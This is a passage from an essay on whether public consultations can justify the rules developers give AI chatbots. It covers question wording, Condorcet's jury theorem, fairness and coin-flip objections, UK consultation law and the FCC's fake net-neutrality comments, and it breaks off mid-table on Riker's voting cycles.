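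However, Page and Shapiro compared answers to identical questions. If a question's wording always pushes undecided people towards "no", the results will be stable because the error is about the same each time.

A simple model shows when this matters. Let *s* be the share of participants with a settled view, *p* the support for a proposal among them, and *q* the support among everyone else. Then:

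observed support = *s*·*p* + (1 − *s*)·*q*

Suppose a developer asks whether its model should write satire about religious leaders. If 60% of participants have a settled view, 60% of those are in favour, and the other 40% of participants split evenly, observed support is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56%. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error, which measures how far such a result typically strays by chance, is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the developer would almost certainly find a majority in favour. The people without a settled view reduce that majority from 60% to 56% but don't change which side wins.

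Now suppose the sponsor asks whether the model should "mock" religious leaders, and the harsher word lowers support among people without a settled view from 50% to 30%. Observed support falls to 36% + 12% = 48%, so the majority is now opposed even though nobody with a settled view has changed their mind. A larger sample would not correct this. With 100,000 participants, the sponsor would still get about 48%, with a standard error of less than 0.2 points, and would be more confident in a result that misrepresents the people with settled views.

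In this example the majority flips once *q* drops below 35%. If at least five-sixths of participants had a settled view, no wording could flip it, because the settled supporters alone would make up at least half the sample. Fewer settled participants are enough if nearly all of them agree. If 90% of them are supporters, only about 56% of participants need a settled view. A sponsor can therefore trust a lopsided result on a familiar subject more than a narrow result on a new one, and many questions about AI are new.

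A sponsor that sees only the 56% cannot tell which situation it is in. It would get the same figure if 20% of participants had a settled view, with 80% of them in favour, and everyone else split evenly. It can learn more by giving each wording to a random half of the sample. An eight-point gap between the halves, as in the satire example, would show that the wording matters, although the sponsor would still have to decide which wording is fairer.

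The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that errors usually cancel out. In *Majorities Against Utility* (2008), he reviews evidence that voters' errors tend to be systematic, so they add up. Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in ratings of AI prompts, where less consistent raters also tended to judge prompts as less harmful.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical argument for trusting large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that all voters have the same probability of choosing correctly, that this probability is above one half, and that one voter's being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches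 1. For an odd number of voters *n*, each with accuracy *a*, the probability is:

P(majority correct) = ∑ C(*n*, *k*) · *a*^*k* · (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, more often than any one voter.

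Majority accuracy rises slowly with group size when voters are barely better than chance. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) reports that if each voter has a 0.51 chance of being right, the majority is right 58% of the time in a group of 101 and about 74% of the time in a group of 1,001. The larger group needs 501 correct votes and casts about 511 on average, but chance alone often shifts that number by about 16.

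The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 1,001 voters has an accuracy of 0.49, the majority is right only about 26% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. A difference of two percentage points in accuracy therefore determines whether a large consultation is a good guide or a bad one, and the result of the vote does not show which. In a later article, Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund point out that if 60% of a large electorate votes for an option, the voters' average accuracy must be either about 0.60 or about 0.40.

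Real consultations break most of Condorcet's conditions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists two more, that there must be exactly two options and that everybody must choose one. Participants in Anthropic's consultation could pass, and OpenAI's participants ranked four replies. The limit of two options is the easiest to relax. List and Goodin proved a version of Condorcet's theorem for several options, where the option with the most votes wins. Voters can then be wrong more often than right, as long as they are more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. Suppose people choose the correct one of four replies with probability 0.4 and the others with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct reply wins outright about 51% of the time with 11 voters, 77% with 51 and 98% with 301. OpenAI's public dataset averages about 17 participants per prompt, so with these probabilities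 the correct reply would often fail to win.

Independence is harder to achieve, because even participants who answer alone can make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives shared evidence, shared concepts and shared surroundings as examples of common causes. In a consultation, the wording of the question is another common cause. When the word "mock" pushes undecided participants towards "no", their errors are no longer independent, and adding participants adds more of the same error.

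Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for common causes. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, provided that circumstances help voters to any given degree at least as often as they mislead them to that degree. But accuracy levels off below certainty, at the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus half the probability that they are neutral. If 70% of a developer's questions steer people towards the right answer, 20% mislead them and 10% do neither, even a very large sample will be right only 75% of the time. Once the sample is large, the developer would gain more from improving its questions than from recruiting more people.

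The theorem does not clearly favour the public over experts either, because experts can also vote, as Steingrüber and Baum note. By List and Goodin's figures, 11 experts with an accuracy of 0.6 reach the right majority decision about 75% of the time, slightly more often than 1,001 members of the public with an accuracy of 0.51. A developer choosing between them on this basis would need to know how accurate each group is and, for value choices, would first need to know what "accurate" means.

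### What "correct" means for a value choice

A jury's verdict is correct if it matches what the defendant did, but it is less clear what would make a rule about religious satire correct. Perhaps there are moral facts and the public is good at detecting them. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension here, because supporters of democratic alignment often start from the premise that nobody can be sure such facts exist. A developer that consults the public because it doubts there is a right answer can't easily defend the result as probably right.

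The theorem does not require moral facts that are independent of what anybody thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions in which each voter tries to judge what is best for themselves, and the correct option for the group is the one that is best for most members. These versions suit the measurement justification much better. A participant's answer is accurate if it matches their own interests or values, and the consultation succeeds if it finds the option that most participants have reason to want.

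But an option that is best for most people can still do more harm than good. Suppose 60 out of 100 users would slightly enjoy a model that jokes about eating disorders, while the other 40 would find it upsetting. If each of the 60 gains one unit of well-being and each of the 40 loses three, the group has a net loss of 60 units, even though the majority judged its own interests perfectly. To avoid this, a sponsor would have to measure how much people care as well as which option they prefer, and compare one person's gains with another's losses.

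All versions of the theorem require the correct answer to exist independently of the vote and of any discussion before it. Shared social values can meet this condition if a society formed them before the consultation, but a view that participants form only in response to the sponsor's questions does not.

### Better questions and constructed preferences

Economists met the same problem when they tried to put a price on nature. When they asked people how much they would pay to protect, say, a wetland, the answers depended heavily on how they asked. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment that suggests why. Researchers asked people to compare the social cost of deaths from various causes with a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The first group put a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard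 loss, and the second at 0.89 times. Taken literally, these ratios value the death at $910,000 for the first group and $8,900 for the second.

Yet the two groups' ratings of 34 causes of death followed almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.94. Gregory and colleagues take this to suggest that participants had a reliable sense of which deaths were more serious but no dollar values in mind. If so, only part of what the researchers wanted to measure existed before they asked. Similarly, someone may know that they want a chatbot to put honesty before tact without knowing whether honesty deserves a 6 or an 8 on OpenAI's scale from −10 to 10.

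Defenders of measurement can still reply that sponsors should ask better questions. Gregory and colleagues recommend finding out which aspects of an issue matter to people, helping them consider each one, and excluding aspects that are irrelevant to the decision. They compare the designer of such a survey to an architect who builds an expression of value rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, likewise propose a "building code" of guidelines against common faults. They add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is to predict behaviour or to design something. A developer predicting which replies people will click on may need their quick reactions, but it has more reason to help them think when it is writing a rule.

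*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should record people's reasons along with their choices. A person who puts their career before their relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which represent what people care about and why, so that a developer can separate lasting values from impulses and addictions. The moral graph, which records which values people consider wiser in a given situation, is one attempt at this, but the paper describes the approach as still mostly theoretical.

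They also point out that even better questions won't be neutral, because a sponsor has to choose a few from endless possible comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, it might ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind. But it must already know something about integrity to see that this question is revealing. The sponsor's own theory of value therefore influences the results before anybody answers.

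The more serious objection is that participants may have no preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that in many domains a preference does not exist before the question is asked. Suppose two sponsors follow the best available guidelines to ask whether a chatbot should remember what users say about their health. One presents the privacy risks first, the other presents the benefits to patients first, and they get opposite majorities. If participants had no view beforehand, neither sponsor has measured it wrongly, but they can claim only to have helped people form a view carefully, not to have found out what people value.

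This objection is strongest when people's answers depend entirely on the method. In the experiment about causes of death, the dollar values depended on the method, but the order of seriousness hardly did. A sponsor could check for similar stability by asking about a value choice in several careful ways. If the results agree, they probably depend little on any one method, and the sponsor can reasonably treat them as a measurement. If they disagree, the sponsor should report the disagreement rather than pick the result it likes best.

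A developer could also test the rule after adopting it, by letting people use models that follow different rules and asking which they would keep. This would bear directly on the original argument that consultation makes people better off, and people would not need a view in advance. But using a model can change what people want from it. Someone who has grown attached to a flattering chatbot may vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it at the start.

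## The case for consultation as a fair procedure

The winner of a clean election has a right to govern that a better-qualified loser lacks, even though some people vote for the first name on the ballot paper and others would have voted differently a week later. The fairness justification applies similar reasoning to AI. If people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion and have to live with one default, giving them an equal say may justify the default even when their answers are poor evidence of what they value.

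### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair rather than for the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth about morality. Even if one did, evidence and argument would not convince everyone, because reasonable people would still disagree about how to live. A developer that built even a correct theory into a powerful AI system would therefore be imposing its values on people who reject them.

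Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on five principles, including transparency and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles require, and companies had written the largest share of the guidelines.

Another fair procedure is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Google DeepMind (2023) tested this idea with a game in which players harvested trees from dense or sparse fields. Players chose between an AI assistant that maximised the group's harvest and one that helped the players in sparse fields. Those who didn't yet know which field they would get were more likely to choose the assistant that helped the disadvantaged players.

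The third is to let people discuss principles and vote on them. Gabriel thinks a vote can add to a good argument because it shows that people have actively endorsed a principle, which makes it binding in a way it otherwise would not be. Gabriel allows that weaker AI systems may not need such endorsement, but thinks systems making decisions on a national or international scale may. The process should also give nobody an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, produce detailed guidance and cope with widespread moral error. A vote alone can't meet the last requirement, since majorities have often accepted serious injustice.

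Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, apply this reasoning to standards that developers commonly use, such as that a model should follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that these standards give incomplete guidance and rest on the wrong kind of justification, because the standards neglect the need to justify a model's behaviour to the people it affects. On their account, a model is aligned when it follows principles that came from a fair process. If they are right, a company can't make up for an unfair process by writing excellent rules.

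### A constitution with public authors

In *Public Constitutional AI*, law professor Abiri (2024) regards Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" as a bid for legitimacy, since it borrows the respect that people have for real constitutions. Citizens respect those partly because they see themselves as the authors. But Anthropic's staff wrote its AI rulebook for humanity in general, and no political community debated or adopted it. Abiri compares it to Facebook's Oversight Board, which resembles a court but gets its authority from the company.

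Abiri proposes a process shaped like an hourglass, with wide participation at both ends. A country would first teach its citizens about AI and collect their proposals. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would then draft the text, partly in private so that they could bargain. Finally, the public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps in a referendum. The country would require developers to train their advanced models on the ratified text, or give them strong incentives to do so. Public "AI courts" would decide example cases to show how its principles apply.

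Anthropic's 2023 consultation resembled the first part of this process, but Huang and colleagues describe no public vote on the finished text. On Abiri's account, this omission is serious because the public makes the drafters' work its own by ratifying it. A developer could partly fix this at little cost by asking the same 1,000 people to approve the final wording.

That would still not make a survey panel a political community. Abiri's full scheme needs a state, and a state that imposed it might face legal challenges, for instance under the American protection against compelled speech. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes that constitutional training works as developers claim, without trying to prove it.

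### From moral uncertainty to an equal say

Steingrüber and Baum examine why moral disagreement should lead to a vote at all. They start from two kinds of uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, so nobody can be sure which rules are right. People also disagree about whether right answers exist, whether they are the same for everyone, and how to find them. The uncertainty extends beyond morality, because a model also has to weigh law and manners, and people disagree about which should come first.

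If a developer could prove that a rule was correct, it would have a theoretical justification for applying the rule to people who objected. A developer who is uncertain lacks that justification, which leaves what Steingrüber and Baum call a justificatory gap. Supporters of democratic alignment hope to fill the gap with a political justification, namely that the people affected by a rule had a say in it. This justification does not require the vote to find the right answer, so it could hold even if the votes were quite unreliable.

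The gap matters only if developers do something to people that needs justifying, such as exercising authority or coercion. Someone with authority, such as a teacher, can give others a reason to act by issuing a command. Someone with coercive power, such as a police officer, can restrict what others are free to do. A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed makes its passenger go slower rather than commanding them to. Steingrüber and Baum therefore consider coercion the more pressing concern. If there is coercion, the coercer is the person or organisation that set the car's rules.

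To show that preventing wrongful coercion is a reason to prefer a democratic process to a decision by experts, its supporters have to defend four propositions:

1. A developer can coerce people through the rules it gives a model.
2. Such coercion would otherwise be unjustified.
3. A democratic process can justify it.
4. Experts who chose the rules could not prevent wrongful coercion in some other way.

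Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four.

### Objections to the coercion argument

The first proposition does not hold where users can easily switch to another model, as in Steingrüber and Baum's example of the shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. Switching is harder for an employee whose company has chosen one assistant, and it is useless if every developer has adopted the same rule. Switching also doesn't help people who aren't users, such as the target of a cruel joke written by a chatbot. Gabriel and Keeling's demand for justification covers that person, but an argument about coercing users does not.

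The second proposition creates a tension because the claim that coercion needs justifying is itself a moral claim, and the argument began with doubts about moral claims. As a possible answer, Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people can be more certain of some moral claims than of others.

Developers may also have another way to justify a rule when they are unsure what is right. The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

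EC(*a*) = ∑ *p*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that moral view *i* is correct, and *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the value of option *a* under that view. Suppose a developer gives a 70% probability to a view under which letting a model mock religion has a value of 10. The developer gives the other 30% to a view under which it has a value of −40. Refusing has a value of 0 under both. Allowing mockery then scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the model should refuse, even though the developer thinks mockery is probably acceptable.

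This method needs no vote, but someone has to choose the probabilities, and a believer and a satirist would choose different ones. Gabriel objects that its users would still have to persuade others who reasonably assign different probabilities. The method therefore helps a developer be consistent but gives outsiders little reason to accept the developer's choice.

The democratic process also needs its own justification. Before any vote, somebody must decide who may take part, how to count the votes and how much support is enough, and people can reasonably reject these decisions. Voting on the rules would raise the same problem. In Anthropic's consultation, the team chose group-aware consensus without asking participants whether they thought it was fair.

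Even a justified process may produce too little agreement. People with deep moral differences may endorse only a few general principles, such as that an AI should be good. A model needs more specific guidance to handle, for example, a request for a joke about a prophet. If the developer supplies that guidance, it is imposing its own values again.

Experts may be able to prevent coercion without a vote. If people could always choose among several models with different values, nobody would have to use one whose rules they rejected, whoever had written them. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that some uses of AI may need both expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against monopolies and against models that are too alike.

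### The coin-flip objection

If fairness were enough to justify a rule, a developer could flip a coin instead of paying for a survey. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) raises this challenge for democracy in general. A coin flip between two proposals favours nobody ("All have an equal chance, since no one has any") and is much cheaper than an election. Yet hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, so Estlund concludes that voting has some merit besides fairness. He suggests that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat more intelligent than a coin flip.

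The objection is a particular problem for consultations with unreliable answers. If all the participants answered at random, a survey on two options would be just as fair as a coin flip and would cost more.

Adding discussion doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund imagines a community that debates its options and then picks at random from those with any support. Everyone has had a fair chance to speak, and each of these options has the same chance of being picked, however many people support it. Someone who would still rather vote presumably thinks people's views after the debate are worth following.

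A simpler reply is that a vote, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. This explains why people prefer votes, and it doesn't assume that majorities are usually right. But it gives up the idea that equal chances are enough, because the decision must also respond to people's opinions. That requires participants to have opinions and the sponsor to act on them.

### Equal chances with 1,000 participants

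Some methods combine chance with responsiveness to people's preferences. In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders defends a procedure in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome. All voters have the same chance of deciding, and more popular options are more likely to win. A survey of 1,000 randomly selected people works on a similar principle but follows majority opinion much more closely.

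Suppose 52% of a population wants a model to give its own opinion on abortion when asked. If everyone has a settled view and the sponsor follows the result, the chance that this majority gets its way depends on the method:

| Method | Chance that the 52% side wins |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% |
| One vote drawn at random | 52% |
| Majority vote of 1,000 people drawn at random | About 89% |
| Majority vote of the whole population | 100% |

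If a sponsor drew 1,000 names at random from the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, each adult would have about a 1 in 260,000 chance of being selected. A voter's chance of deciding a national election is also small, and few people consider elections unfair for that reason. A small consultation can therefore be fair to people who aren't selected, provided they had the same chance as everyone else.

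The developers' consultations did not meet this condition, because Anthropic's screening and OpenAI's language requirement left some people with no chance at all.

Equal chances may also be the wrong standard. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory to argue that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. Someone recovering from an eating disorder has more at stake in a chatbot's rules on dieting than someone who never discusses food with it. A sponsor that accepted this argument might give the person in recovery a greater chance of selection, but it would have to decide whose claims were strongest before consulting anyone.

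### Equality, influence and respect for judgement

Three political philosophers' accounts of democracy suggest other replies to the coin-flip objection. These accounts concern states, where citizens can vote and the result binds the government.

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that institutions should treat people as equals in a way those people can see. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they tend to favour arrangements that suit themselves. An equal say lets everyone correct for the biases of others and shows that nobody's interests count for less. A coin flip would also treat everyone's interests alike, but only by ignoring them. Estlund finds this approach promising because it treats outcomes as relevant but doesn't judge democracy by them alone.

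A consultation could meet part of Christiano's standard if the sponsor chose participants at random and published the procedure, since people who weren't selected could see that they had been treated no worse than others. The sponsor's power to ignore the result is a greater obstacle. A company has a commercial interest in what its model may do, so its bias is among those that most need correcting, yet the company makes the final decision.

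Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that democracy matters because it prevents some people from standing above others. When everyone has an equal opportunity to influence a decision, nobody is subject to another person's superior power. If a coin flip settles the decision, nobody controls the outcome either. But somebody has to choose the options and decide when to flip the coin, and a defender of Kolodny's view can insist that people need equal influence over those decisions too.

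This reply gives developers little support. Participants may have the same influence as one another, but the developer chooses the questions and decides whether to act on the answers. A king who surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen subjects and then did as he pleased would still have power over them. People's ability to switch to another model may reduce this inequality more than a survey does. A developer could also reduce it by committing in advance to follow the result on certain questions.

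Jeremy Waldron's reply, based on *Law and Disagreement* (1999), is that a majority vote respects each person's judgement. It gives each person's opinion as much weight as possible without giving it more than anyone else's, whereas a coin flip treats opinions equally by giving them no weight. The argument doesn't require the majority to be right, only that people have formed a judgement about what their community should do.

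Anthropic's consultation fits this reply better than OpenAI's. Anthropic asked people to vote on rules for a chatbot, which calls for a judgement about how it should treat everyone. OpenAI asked people to rank replies to particular prompts. Someone can enjoy a one-sided political essay but still think a chatbot used by millions should not write it. If a developer treats that enjoyment as a vote on the rule, it does not respect the person's judgement about the rule.

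Waldron's reply is also weaker when the sponsor can overrule participants. A company that reads and responds to participants' reasons shows them more respect than one that never asked, but it treats them as advisers rather than as people who share in the decision. People outside the sample get even less respect, since their opinions have no weight.

### Estlund's middle position

Estlund wants a procedure to be fair and to have some tendency to produce good decisions. Judged in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept, it must do better than a random choice and be the best of the procedures that do. A decision made this way can be wrong and still be legitimate. This standard suits unreliable public input fairly well, because participants can make many errors as long as their answers do better than chance.

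Estlund argues that even if experts would make better decisions, that does not give them the right to rule. He calls assuming that it does the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if some people do know better, others can reasonably doubt that they do. For example, an atheist can reasonably reject laws that depend on the pope's knowledge of God's will, even if the pope has such knowledge. But Estlund disregards some objections, such as those based on a belief that one race should rule the others.

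When a sponsor may override participants, the procedure to assess includes both the survey and the company's review. The review might improve decisions, since staff may know about risks that participants overlooked. For example, people with very different values can recognise the danger OpenAI saw in tailored political messages. But if staff overruled the public out of distaste, they would be asking people to accept them as moral experts, and on Estlund's view reasonable people may refuse.

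Estlund's standard may still be too demanding for consultations, or even elections. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that real democratic procedures are no better than a coin flip at selecting correct policies. It also argues that reasonable people would have less cause to reject reducing the power of the ignorant than increasing the power of experts. Anthropic's screening had a slightly similar effect. But reading news about AI doesn't make someone a better judge of whether a chatbot should be blunt with a grieving user, so the screening reduced equality without clearly improving the decision.

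Similar demands arise when public agencies have to choose between AI systems. De Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, discusses the Swedish Public Employment Service, which used a neural network to predict which jobseekers would find work. The network was right 68% of the time, while a model that was easier to explain was right 66% of the time. When values conflict in such a choice and neither option is clearly better, de Fine Licht holds that random selection is not enough, because the people affected need a justification they can accept. The decision should come from a process that meets six conditions:

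- The agency publishes its decisions and reasons.
- The reasons are ones that all parties could accept.
- The process includes everyone affected, especially groups that are usually left out.
- Participants cooperate on fair terms, with help to understand AI if they need it.
- People can appeal, and the agency can revise its decision.
- Somebody enforces these conditions.

The developers' consultations partly met some of these conditions. OpenAI published reasons for refusing some proposals, but Anthropic screened for familiarity with AI instead of teaching participants about it. Neither company reported giving participants a right of appeal or giving an outside body the power to enforce the result.

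## The case for consultation as accountability

A developer that keeps the final decision can't give participants an equal say, but it can still owe them an explanation. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question them, judge their answers and perhaps impose consequences. A consultation can create this relationship if the developer publishes what people told it, gives reasons for what it did in response, and faces challenges to those reasons.

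OpenAI makes part of this case when it calls its rulebook "a transparency and accountability tool". It argues that publishing rules restrains a company because the company then has to make any change openly. Published rules also help users tell whether a refusal they dislike is a fault in the model or a policy they can criticise. A consultation adds objections that staff may not have thought of, and the people who raised them can check whether the company replied.

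On this view, a participant's answer is an objection the developer should respond to, so the exact number of people who gave it matters less. Suppose some participants object that a model's refusal to discuss dieting leaves people recovering from eating disorders with nobody to ask. The developer owes them a reply whether 8% or 15% of the sample raised the point. If rewording the question moved the figure from one to the other, the objection would be just as strong.

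But somebody has to raise it. If a share *f* of the population would do so when asked, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen participants raises it is:

P(raised) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1,000 participants, an objection that one person in 200 would raise has about a 99% chance of coming up. Even if these people are inconsistent and each mentions it only half the time, the chance is about 92%. The chance is much lower when few people see each question. With 17 participants per prompt, roughly the average in OpenAI's published data, an objection shared by 5% of people has only a 58% chance of coming up. People whom the sponsor excludes can't raise any objections, however many others it recruits.

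### The Gunning principles

British public law treats consultation in much this way. In 1985 a judge quashed the London borough of Brent's decision to close two schools because the council had not consulted parents properly. He accepted four requirements proposed by the barrister Stephen Sedley, which lawyers call the Gunning principles after the case:

- The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
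- It must give enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it intelligently and respond.
- It must give them adequate time.
- It must conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides.

Lower courts used these principles for decades before the country's highest court first approved them, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) points out. The approval came in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Central government had cut its funding for council tax relief, a discount for poorer households, by about 10%. Haringey, another London borough, proposed to recover the whole shortfall from recipients of working age, who would lose about a fifth of their relief. It delivered documents to 36,000 households and gave them nearly twelve weeks to reply.

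The documents presented this loss as the inevitable result of the government's cut, although Haringey could have raised council tax, reduced services or drawn on its reserves of £76.8 million. Of English councils, 58% had absorbed at least part of the shortfall in other ways. The judges held the consultation unlawful because Haringey had neither outlined these alternatives nor explained why it rejected them.

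The questionnaire results played no part in that reasoning. Of the 1,251 people who returned the form, 43% agreed with applying the cut equally and 44% disagreed, a gap that slightly different wording could have reversed. The court's criticism would still have applied if 80% had agreed, because they would have done so without an outline of the alternatives. But one of the judges, Lord Wilson, endorsed the protest of one campaigner, the Reverend Paul Nicolson, who had asked why Haringey couldn't absorb the cut as other councils had. Responses also helped change the scheme, since Haringey cited them when it exempted disabled people from the cut.

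Lord Wilson gave three purposes for fair consultation. It leads to better decisions by testing the information behind them, spares people a sense of injustice, and reflects the democratic principle. Lord Reed put less weight on fairness and more on the purpose of this law, which he thought was to let the public take part in the decision. On either view, people need to know enough to challenge the authority.

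The case also shows that courts may do little about a bad consultation. The UK Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but didn't order a new one, because the scheme would have run for two years by then. There is also no general duty to consult. The duty usually comes from a statute, though a public authority can also create one through its own promises or established practice. These principles don't bind a private company such as OpenAI, but they are a well-tried standard for judging whether its consultation gave people a real chance to object.

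### OpenAI's survey under the four tests

OpenAI ran its 2025 survey before drafting any changes, so in one sense it consulted at a formative stage. But participants never saw a proposal, and the prompts covered principles already in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, as Hitzig and colleagues explain. OpenAI's reviewers also weighed the answers against product changes already under way, and changes to the rules with the most authority were less likely to be adopted. The survey therefore meets the test of consulting at a formative stage fairly well for the defaults, but it is doubtful whether it does so for the rules above them.

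OpenAI's consultation was weakest in the information it gave participants. They saw neither the Spec nor the reasons behind it, including the danger of large-scale persuasion that OpenAI later cited against tailored political content. A similar gap made Haringey's consultation unlawful. OpenAI did better than Haringey in letting each participant compare four different replies. But a participant who saw four replies to a request for erotica still wouldn't know why OpenAI forbids it, and so couldn't point out errors in its reasoning.

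Participants had up to 20 prompts to get through, and OpenAI itself concludes that future surveys should give people more context and more time to deliberate. Nobody had time to comment on the proposals, because OpenAI published the survey's findings and its decisions on the same day. It could probably have arranged a second round in which participants reviewed the rules it had drafted from their answers, since Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants to rank new replies for a follow-up study.

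OpenAI's consultation did best on conscientious consideration. OpenAI published reasons for its main refusals, and its researchers reworked proposals during the internal review to keep them close to what participants wanted. But OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, so an objection that only a few people raised could disappear before the review began. The accountability justification is supposed to protect exactly those objections. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's own account of its review. In Haringey's case, Lord Wilson could not work out why the council had rejected the alternatives, even though the judges had read its internal reports.

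### Fake comments on net neutrality

American federal agencies have a stricter duty to reply. Before making most kinds of rules, an agency must publish a proposal and invite written comments. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, explains that agencies must consider all relevant submissions and put them in a public file. Agencies must also respond to comments that raise significant issues, and a court can send a rule back if they don't.

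The system came under strain in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its repeal of net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, which favoured repeal. Firms hired for the campaign copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data from a breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments for keeping the rules, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million.

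The comments were worthless as a measure of public opinion because over 80% were fake and the remaining commenters were not a random sample. The FCC defended itself by saying it had not counted them. According to a document reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Myth vs. Fact*, more than 7.5 million identical comments came from about 50,000 names and addresses, and the plan rested on facts and law rather than the quantity of comments. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, later told members of Congress that false names had not affected the agency's ability to review the record and make a reasoned judgment, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Pai's Response to Members of Congress Regarding Restoring Internet Freedom*.

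This defence fits the accountability view. A million copies of an argument require the same reply as one, so the fraud should not change the agency's task. When opponents challenged the repeal in court, the judges likewise looked at the agency's reasoning. They declined to strike down the whole order, as Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) records, but sent it back because the FCC had failed to consider three matters. The Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand* lists these as public safety, access to utility poles, and a programme that subsidises phone and internet service for poorer households. In 2020 the FCC addressed them and kept the repeal, so the duty to reply had made it give more reasons but not change its decision.

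The fraud still did damage. The FCC could answer genuine arguments only if its staff could find them among 22 million filings. When a newspaper sued for the FCC's records, the judge wrote that if fakes drown out genuine comment, "then the notice-and-comment process has failed", as Common Dreams (2020) reports. The industry campaign also wanted numbers for their own sake, and its internal documents referred to giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover", according to Arbel. Fake comments could therefore make the repeal look more legitimate than it was, even if no official relied on them. People whose names the firms had used were also on record as holding views they had never expressed, and when they complained, the FCC invited them to file another statement.

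The fraud thus damages the repeal's legitimacy less if that legitimacy rests on the agency's reasons than if it rests on public support. In its defence, the FCC said it had not relied on comments filed under multiple names that simply supported or opposed the policy. But if an agency treats every bare statement of support or opposition this way, most ordinary people who write in will have no influence. Mendelson (2021), a law professor who commented on the federal recommendations, objects that the views of ordinary individuals are relevant to many rules and that agencies should not dismiss mass comments as a nuisance.

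Her objection is especially strong for value choices about AI. A parent who writes "I don't want a chatbot flirting with my son" has identified what is at stake without supplying data or a legal argument. Another user may object just as sincerely to a chatbot that treats adults like children. The developer can reply thoughtfully to both but must still choose a default. It may then want to know how many people are on each side, so proportions matter more than the accountability view suggests.

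### Riker on voting without a popular will

The political scientist William Riker made a similar argument about elections in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), which distinguishes two views of what voting is for. On the populist view, voting reveals the will of the people, which the government should then carry out. On the liberal view, which Riker associated with James Madison, voting only has to let citizens remove officials.

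Riker thought the populist view could not survive the results of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a one-sided political essay. The model could refuse, write the essay, or write it with a note on the opposing case. Three equally large groups rank these policies:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
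|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse | Add a note | Write it |
| B | Add a note | Write it | Refuse |
| C | Write it | Refuse | Add a note |

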